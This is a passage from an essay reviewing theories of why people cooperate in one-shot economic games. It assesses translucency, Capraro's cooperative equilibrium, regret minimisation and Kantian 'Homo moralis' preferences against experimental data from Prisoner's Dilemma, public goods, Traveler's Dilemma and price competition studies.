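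The replication by Busemeyer and colleagues reproduces the original pattern most closely, but it raises two problems for the theory. First, the experimenters truthfully told the 88 participants that they were playing against computer agents, yet participants cooperated in 34% of the games where they didn't know the computer's choice. People seem to have little reason to expect a computer program to sense their guilt, though they may treat programs as if they were human. Second, participants always played each set of payoffs without knowing the computer's choice before they played it with that knowledge. Cooperation tends to fall as people play more games, so repetition may explain some of the gap between the two conditions.

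The pattern also seems to depend on how hard the payoffs are to compare. In *Testing Two Explanations for the Disjunction Effect in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Hristova and Grinberg recorded participants' eye movements and found that the effect disappeared when the payoffs were simple and remained when they were complex. Simple payoffs don't make a defection harder to notice, so the theory doesn't explain this result. The result suggests that at least some participants cooperated because they hadn't worked out that defecting paid more whatever the other player did.

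Other experiments provide much stronger evidence against the theory. A selfish translucent player should always defect when responding to choices that others have already made. In the strategy method, the others' contributions are fixed when a person's table counts, so such a player should write zero in every row. Only about 5% of Gächter and Marino Fages's participants did. In the sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas of Gächter, Lee and Sefton, only about 13% of second movers always defected in all eight games. Some of this cooperation may come from confusion, but fear of detection by the other players can't explain it.

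### Why would anyone expect a stranger to notice?

Capraro and Halpern accept that belief in detection is arguably inappropriate in an anonymous experiment, but they argue that people bring it from daily life, where they deal with others face to face, give themselves away, and meet the same people again. They also assume that players intend to cooperate in the first place, on the similar ground that people may carry over habits of cooperating. They need this assumption because belief in detection explains why someone who intends to cooperate doesn't change her mind, but not why she intended to cooperate. Their support for it comes from experiments by Rand and colleagues in which people cooperated more when they had to decide quickly, a result that other researchers have since disputed.

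The best evidence for the belief comes from Gilovich and colleagues, who found that people overestimate how well others can read their inner states. Liars, for example, thought that their lies were easier to detect than they were. But this bias concerns people whom others can see or hear. It doesn't follow that someone typing a choice on Mechanical Turk expects a stranger to detect it in time to respond.

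Capraro and Halpern also cite studies in which images of watching eyes made people give more in public goods games or drop less litter. In 2016 they described this evidence as growing, but two meta-analyses that Northover and colleagues published in 2017 found no evidence that such images make people more generous. Even if the effect were real, we would learn little about α from it. Someone who gives more when shown the eyes may be worried about her reputation, or the eyes may remind her of a social norm. Neither involves the other player changing his choice. And if the eyes did raise α, we still wouldn't know how visible people feel without them.

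Experience may not correct a false belief that others will notice a defection, because a person who always cooperates never learns what would have happened if she had defected. Capraro and Halpern use this to define a "translucent equilibrium", in which cooperation survives even though everyone is right about how often others cooperate, because they are mistaken only about what would follow a defection. But people who do defect can learn that nobody reacted. If many participants cooperated only because they feared detection, this might help explain why contributions fall over repeated rounds.

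A second version of the theory doesn't require the other player to react. A player may worry that her wider social group will find out what she did and think worse of her. In the 2019 version of their paper, Capraro and Halpern extend this to people who think that God may be watching. This theory can explain why people cooperate after the others have chosen, because an audience can judge a second mover too. It can also explain giving in the dictator game, where nobody can respond. Capraro and Halpern cite an experiment in which people chose between gaining a sum while another person lost it, and losing the sum while the other gained it. About one in six strictly preferred to lose the money. Charness and Rabin's theory can't explain this, because the total and the lowest earnings are the same either way. But some people may expect their friends to admire the sacrifice.

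However, this version is much less testable than the first. If a person loses a fixed amount of esteem when she is caught defecting, she will cooperate when c is small, regardless of b, like Ben in the stakes example. To predict that cooperation rises with b, we have to add the assumption that the group thinks worse of people who withhold larger benefits. That assumption is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to distinguish from altruism.

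### Predictions that could separate it from its rivals

Capraro and Halpern make two predictions that, as far as they knew, nobody had tested. The first is that claims in the Traveler's Dilemma should rise with the distance between the highest and lowest claims allowed. With a bonus of 2, a player needs an α of about 1% and a β of about 2% to claim the maximum when claims run from 2 to 100, but about 8% and 22% when they run from 2 to 11. The second is that a higher top price should raise cooperation in price competition, and that only the ratio of the floor to the top price matters. With four sellers, a floor of 2 and an α of 0.5, raising the top price from 100 to 1,000 lowers the necessary β from 0.29 to 0.13. With two sellers, a higher top price should make almost no difference, because β is hardly a constraint and the necessary α stays at about a half.

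We would learn little about detection from either prediction. A selfish player who expects some high claims and doesn't think anyone can notice anything also has more reason to claim high when the range is wide. Capraro and Halpern more usefully propose finding out directly whether, and how strongly, people believe others can detect their intentions.

A simple experiment could test through behaviour whether people cooperate because they fear that the other player will notice their defection and respond. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, half of the participants would learn that the other player is choosing at the same moment. The other half would learn that he chose the day before, but not what he chose. Both groups would face the same payoffs and uncertainty, and altruism and inequality aversion predict the same cooperation rate in both, as long as the timing doesn't change what participants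 expect of him. If people cooperate out of fear of being noticed, cooperation should collapse in the second group.

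## Can reasoning as a group, or as if others will choose alike, explain the patterns?

Theories in which players reason as a group correctly predict the direction of nearly every pattern, but the cooperation rates they predict are often far from those observed. Theories in which each player asks what would happen if others chose as she does make the same predictions as altruism in the standard games, so other kinds of experiments are needed to tell the two apart.

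### Capraro's cooperative equilibrium

Capraro's 2013 theory assumes that people forecast how the game would go if everyone acted alone and if the players formed a coalition, then act on the better forecast, rather than thinking as individuals from the start. Capraro illustrates this with a Prisoner's Dilemma that Dreber and colleagues ran on Mechanical Turk, where T was 20 cents, R was 15, P was 5 and S was zero.

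1. If both players act alone, both defect. Neither gains by changing, so each can count on 5 cents.
2. If they act as a coalition, both cooperate and earn 15 cents, but either may leave. A player who leaves gains 5 cents if the partner stays and loses 10 if the partner leaves too. Capraro sets the probability of leaving at the possible gain divided by the gain plus the loss, which is 5/15, or one third.
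3. A player who stays therefore expects 15 cents with probability two-thirds and nothing otherwise, or 10 cents on average.
4. The coalition's forecast is better, so the players rule out any pair of strategies that would give either of them less than 10 cents on average. Within that limit, each defects as often as possible. If both cooperate with probability x, each expects 5 + 10x cents, so x is one half.

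The theory predicts 50% cooperation in the game run by Dreber and colleagues, who observed 58% with one description of the game and 65% with another. Capraro also applies the theory to a game with payoffs of 10, 7, 3 and 0, where it predicts 25% cooperation. In that game, 37% of participants cooperated in the laboratory and 47% cooperated online, where the stakes were a tenth as large.

In the simple game with a benefit b and a cost c, the same steps give a cooperation rate of (b − 2c)/(b − c), or zero if b is less than 2c. The theory correctly predicts that cooperation rises with the benefit and falls with the cost, and multiplying all the payoffs by ten does not change the predicted rate. But the predicted rise is too steep. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, the theory predicts no cooperation, while Capraro, Jordan and Rand's participants transferred roughly 58%. At a ratio of 10, it predicts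 89%, and they transferred close to 80%.

Gächter and colleagues' eight games are a harder test because T, P and S vary separately. Each cell below gives the rate for the higher value of S, then the rate for the lower value.

| T | P | Predicted | Students, all eight games | Online workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 67%, 66% | 49%, 45% | 61%, 64% |
| 800 | 200 | 21%, 15% | 36%, 38% | 59%, 53% |
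| 600 | 400 | 0%, 0% | 38%, 33% | 47%, 50% |
| 800 | 400 | 0%, 0% | 28%, 28% | 56%, 53% |

The theory roughly predicts how the games rank by students' cooperation, and it correctly predicts that S has almost no effect. In the four games where P was 400, it predicts no cooperation, but around 30% of students and half of the online workers cooperated. It also predicts that temptation has a very large effect, but no such effect appeared among people who saw only one game.

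The formula for the probability of leaving is part of the problem. Capraro acknowledges that there are many ways to compare the gain from leaving with the loss, and he chose one that seemed natural. The fourth step is harder to defend, because it isn't clear why a player who wants to defect as often as possible would respect a minimum payoff for her partner. Capraro calls this constraint a "tacit binding" and assumes that each player knows the other is reasoning in the same way.

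The predicted rate also describes the population rather than individual students. If every student had cooperated at random with the predicted probability, almost none would have cooperated in all eight games, but 8% did.

### More than two players

Barcelo and Capraro extended the theory to larger groups. Each player assumes that the others decide independently whether to leave the coalition. If anyone leaves, the player plans for the worst case, in which everybody else defects.

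In the shared-benefit Prisoner's Dilemma, each of the other players leaves with probability c/b, so the chance that all of them stay is (1 − c/b)^(N−1), which shrinks quickly as the group grows. In the public goods game, each of the other players leaves with probability (1 − ρ)/(ρ(N − 1)), which falls as N rises because a bigger coalition has more to lose. The theory therefore predicts that larger groups cooperate less in the Prisoner's Dilemma and more in the public goods game, with no adjustable parameters. Neither simple altruism nor inequality aversion predicts both effects.

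| Game | Group size | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game, ρ = 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 39% |
| Public goods game, ρ = 0.5 | 40 | 35% | 69% |
| Shared-benefit Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 50% | 41% |
| Shared-benefit Prisoner's Dilemma | 11 | 0% | 26% |

Three of the four predictions are at least 25 points too low. Barcelo and Capraro acknowledge that the numbers are "still quite off" and suggest adding random errors to the theory. That would raise the predictions of zero, but it would also give the theory a free parameter, and having none was its main attraction.

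Random errors probably wouldn't be enough to explain contributions in large public goods groups. As N grows, the predicted contribution approaches e^(−(1−ρ)/ρ), which gives a ceiling of 37% at ρ = 0.5 and 22% at ρ = 0.4. Random errors can't lift an average from 22% to above half, but Wu and colleagues' groups of 20 and 40, which played once at ρ = 0.4, contributed 70% and 66%.

In the shared-benefit game, cooperation is predicted to fall too quickly as groups grow. With a benefit three times the cost, it should drop from 50% in pairs to 17% in groups of three, and to zero in groups of four or more. Assuming the worst whenever one other person defects makes sense in a pair, where that is the worst case, but in a group of eleven it means treating one defection as if all ten others had defected.

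Even the predicted direction of the group-size effect depends on details of the theory. In an earlier working paper, *A Solution Concept for Games with Altruism and Cooperation*, Capraro (2013) predicted that contributions to a public good first fall and then rise as group size increases.

### Prices and the price floor

The theory does best in price competition. When the highest allowed price is H, the predicted price is

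H × (H/((H − 1)N))^(N−1),

or the price floor if that is higher. With a top price of 100 and a floor of 2, sellers should charge about 51 in pairs, 11 in groups of three and 2 in groups of four. In the last round of Dufwenberg and Gneezy's sessions, average winning prices were between 20 and 38 in pairs, between 3 and 6 in threes, and between 2 and 3 in fours. But in the first round, posted prices did not depend reliably on the number of rivals. If sellers had been forecasting in the way the theory describes, they should have charged different prices from the start.

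Capraro and Halpern point out that the theory fails to predict the effect of the price floor. The floor appears in the formula only as a lower limit, so raising it from 2 to 10 leaves the predicted price for two sellers at 51. In the experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues, however, a higher floor reduced profits. The floor does not affect a seller's forecast for the coalition because she earns nothing if she keeps her price high and is undercut, whatever the floor is.

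### Certain cooperation, and regret

Rong and Halpern proposed a different theory, also called cooperative equilibrium, in which players aim for outcomes with a high total payoff. Capraro objects in a working paper that their earlier version predicts certain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Traveler's Dilemma. If everyone always cooperates, raising the benefit or the bonus can't change how much people cooperate. Capraro and Halpern add that, with more than two players, the theory predicts neither the fall in cooperation with more sellers nor the rise with group size in public goods games.

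Iterated regret minimisation, studied by Renou and Schlag and by Halpern and Pass, assumes that players try to minimise regret rather than maximise earnings. For each option, a player works out the largest possible gap between what she would earn and the most she could have earned, given the other player's choice. She keeps the options where this gap is smallest, assumes the other player has done the same, and repeats the calculation with the remaining options.

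In the Traveler's Dilemma, claiming too little can cost a player a lot if the other claims the maximum, while claiming too much costs her at most about twice the bonus. Regret minimisers therefore claim the maximum minus twice the bonus, plus one cent, unless the bonus is very large. The table shows what both theories predict for Capra and colleagues' game, in which claims range from 80 to 200 cents.

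| Bonus | Average claim, last five rounds | Capraro's cooperative equilibrium | Regret minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 195 | 196 | 191 |
| 10 | 186 | 191 | 181 |
| 20 | 119 | 181 | 161 |
| 25 | 138 | 176 | 151 |
| 50 | 85 | 151 | 101 |
| 80 | 81 | 121 | 81 |

Regret minimisation fits better, especially at the large bonuses, and it has no free parameters either. But it can't explain any cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma or the public goods game, because a player who chooses a dominant strategy never has reason to regret it.

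### What if everyone did as I do?

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed in 2013 that some people are partly guided by a version of Immanuel Kant's rule that we should act only on principles we could want everyone to follow. They call such a person *Homo moralis*. She values each option at

(1 − κ) × (what she expects to earn) + κ × (what she would earn if the others chose the same option).

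The number κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to morality. At 0 she is selfish, and at 1 she ignores what others will actually do.

Dora, whose κ is 0.4, plays the simple Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 30 cents and c = 10 cents. She thinks the other player will cooperate with probability 0.4, so she expects to earn 2 cents by cooperating and 12 by defecting. If both players cooperated she would earn 20 cents, and if both defected she would earn nothing. She gives a weight of 0.6 to her expected earnings and 0.4 to what she would earn if both chose alike. Cooperating is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2 to her and defecting 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 0 = 7.2, so she cooperates.

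In general, cooperating costs her c in actual earnings and is worth b − c more if everyone does the same. She cooperates if κ(b − c) ≥ (1 − κ)c, which simplifies to

κb ≥ c.

Her expectation of the other player drops out. In the public goods game, contributing a unit costs her 1 − ρ, and if everyone did it she would gain ρN − 1. She contributes if κ(ρN − 1) ≥ (1 − κ)(1 − ρ), which simplifies to

κρ(N − 1) ≥ 1 − ρ.

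Clara, in the previous section, cooperates because she thinks others might notice a defection and copy it. Dora knows that defecting would not change what anyone else does, but she dislikes choosing what she would not want everyone to choose.

According to *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), Alger and Weibull also proved that evolution would lead to a κ equal to how often people meet others like themselves. If people met at random, κ would be zero. The result might explain why a concern of this kind exists, but it can't be used to work out how large κ is among students or online workers.

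### One threshold, three theories

Altruism, the fear of being noticed and Kantian morality all lead to the same two conditions for cooperation. If t stands for the personal trait in each theory, a person cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if t × b ≥ c and in the public goods game if t × ρ(N − 1) ≥ 1 − ρ.

| Theory | The trait t | Why the benefit matters |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | *a*, the value of another person's cent compared with one's own | Others would receive it |
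| Translucency | αβ, the chance that another player would cooperate but would notice a defection and defect too | Others would withdraw it |
| Kantian morality | κ, the weight on what would happen if everyone chose alike | She would receive it if others chose as she does |

Someone with a t of 0.36 makes the same choices in these games whichever theory is true. By changing b, c, ρ or N, researchers can therefore learn how t varies in a population, but not which theory is true. Like altruism, Kantian morality doesn't predict the fall in cooperation when a fixed benefit is shared among more people.

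We might hope to separate altruism from Kantian morality by varying T, R, P and S individually. Suppose a player expects the other to cooperate with probability p. Cooperating costs her p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S) on average, which we can call A. The two conditions are then

*a* ≥ A/(p(R − S) + (1 − p)(T − P))

κ ≥ A/(A + R − P).

The denominators differ by (2p − 1)(T + S − R − P). They are equal when T + S = R + P, as in the simple game, or when the player thinks cooperation and defection are equally likely (p = 0.5). In Gächter and colleagues' game with T = 800, R = 500, P = 200 and S = 90, both thresholds are 0.41 at p = 0.5. At p = 0.8, they are 0.58 for altruism and 0.47 for Kantian morality. An experimenter would have to know people's expectations quite accurately to detect a gap of that size.

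The Traveler's Dilemma and price competition also give this explanation little support. Kantian morality predicts the right directions, but it gives players little reason not to undercut by one cent, because each loses almost nothing if everyone does the same. In the Traveler's Dilemma, a player who expects a claim of 300 needs a κ of at least 0.8 to match it when the bonus is 5, and more than 0.99 when the bonus is 180.

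### Letting one player move first

The theories' predictions differ more when one player sees the other's choice before making her own. A selfish second mover should always defect, even if she is translucent. Altruists and Kantians may still cooperate, but in different circumstances.

Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, tested this with 96 students in Zurich. The payoffs were T = 50, R = 30, P = 10 and S = 5, with ten units worth 3 Swiss francs. Each student chose a first move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection, and estimated how often others would cooperate in reply to each move. A die then decided whose first move and whose reply would count.

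Returning cooperation costs an altruist 20 and gives the other player 25, so she does it if *a* is at least 0.8. Cooperating with a defector costs her 5 and gives the other player 40, so an *a* of 0.125 is enough. Anyone altruistic enough to return cooperation should therefore also cooperate with a defector, which means altruism can't explain people who cooperate only with cooperators.

Kantian morality can explain the patterns. Each student was equally likely to move first or second, so she could ask what her plan for both roles would earn if both players followed it. If the plan is to cooperate as first mover and return cooperation as second mover, each player earns 30. If it is to cooperate as first mover but exploit cooperation as second mover, they earn an average of 27.5 across the two roles. Because this difference is small, a Kantian who expects 56% of first movers to cooperate needs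 a κ of about 0.7 to return cooperation. She has no moral reason to cooperate with a defector, because nobody following her plan would defect first.

| Reply to cooperation | Reply to defection | Share of students | Of these, cooperated as first mover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Defect | 47% | 29% |
| Cooperate | Defect | 38% | 92% |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 9% | 78% |
| Defect | Cooperate | 6% | 17% |

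More than a third of the students matched the first mover's choice, so simple altruism cannot explain their behavior. Over half cooperated with at least one kind of first mover, which rules out a purely selfish fear of being noticed.

First moves are less informative. Given how often students cooperated in reply, a selfish first mover would have earned about 16.7 by cooperating and 16.3 by defecting. Students who returned cooperation expected 67% of others to do the same, while those who always defected expected 35%. The actual figure was 47%. People who cooperate seem to overestimate how many others will, which is one reason beliefs and preferences are hard to separate.

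Miettinen and colleagues then counted how many students' choices each theory could accommodate, given the beliefs those students had stated.

| Theory | Parameters | Students whose choices fit |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0 | 28% |
| Altruism | 1 | 44% |
| Fehr and Schmidt's inequality aversion | 2 | 60% |
| Charness and Rabin's model without reciprocity | 2 | 82% |
| Charness and Rabin's model with reciprocity | 3 | 83% |
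| Kantian morality | 1 | 83% |

Kantian morality does as well as the best of its rivals with fewer parameters, but these percentages overstate how well every theory fits, because Miettinen and colleagues divided the students into eight groups by their choices and picked the best parameters for each group. Because a theory flexible enough to allow anything would score 100%, they also subtracted the share of possible observations that each theory would have fitted, and in other comparisons they penalised theories for extra parameters. Across eight such comparisons, the two versions of Charness and Rabin's model were among the best, though Kantian morality or inequality aversion did better than them in some. With one game and 96 people, the order of the top theories is uncertain. The low score of simple altruism is much harder to attribute to chance.

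### Estimating several motives at once

People may have more than one motive, and comparing single theories against each other can't detect that. Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (journal version 2024), estimated several motives together. Their 136 participants in Tilburg each played 18 two-player games for money: six sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas, six small trust games, and six small ultimatum games in which the first mover chose between an equal and an unequal split. Everyone made choices in both roles and reported what they expected others to do.

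The statistical model gave each person three numbers: how much they minded earning less than their opponent, how much they minded earning more, and how Kantian they were (κ). The effects of the three can be separated because a person who cares only about actual payoffs responds to what she expects her opponent to do, while a Kantian also gives weight to a hypothetical opponent who plays exactly as she does.

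The model that best described the participants as a whole combined a dislike of inequality with Kantian morality, measured by κ. A model with two types of people fitted much better. One type disliked both being ahead and being behind, the other disliked only being behind, and both had a positive κ. In a model with three types, κ was also positive for all three. Including κ substantially improved the fit.

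Van Leeuwen and Alger then added reciprocity, which lets people care more about a first mover who behaved well and less about one who behaved badly. This changed the estimates of how much people minded being ahead or behind, but hardly changed the estimates of κ. This is the best evidence that κ measures something other than a taste for repaying kindness. It does not prove that people consciously ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Someone who follows a learned rule such as "do your part" might make the same choices, and errors in the reported beliefs could also affect the estimates of κ.

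The estimates for individuals are noisier than those for groups. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025), which uses the same data to predict choices in dictator and ultimatum games, reports that only 112 of the participants had all three estimates between −2 and 2. *Homo moralis* makes sense only if κ is between 0 and 1, and the paper kept 96 participants after allowing for risk aversion and requiring κ to be in that range.

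Both experiments used only pairs. If κ were smaller in larger groups, perhaps because one person's example seems to matter less there, Kantian morality could explain why cooperation falls when more people share a fixed benefit. Testing this would require estimating κ at several group sizes.
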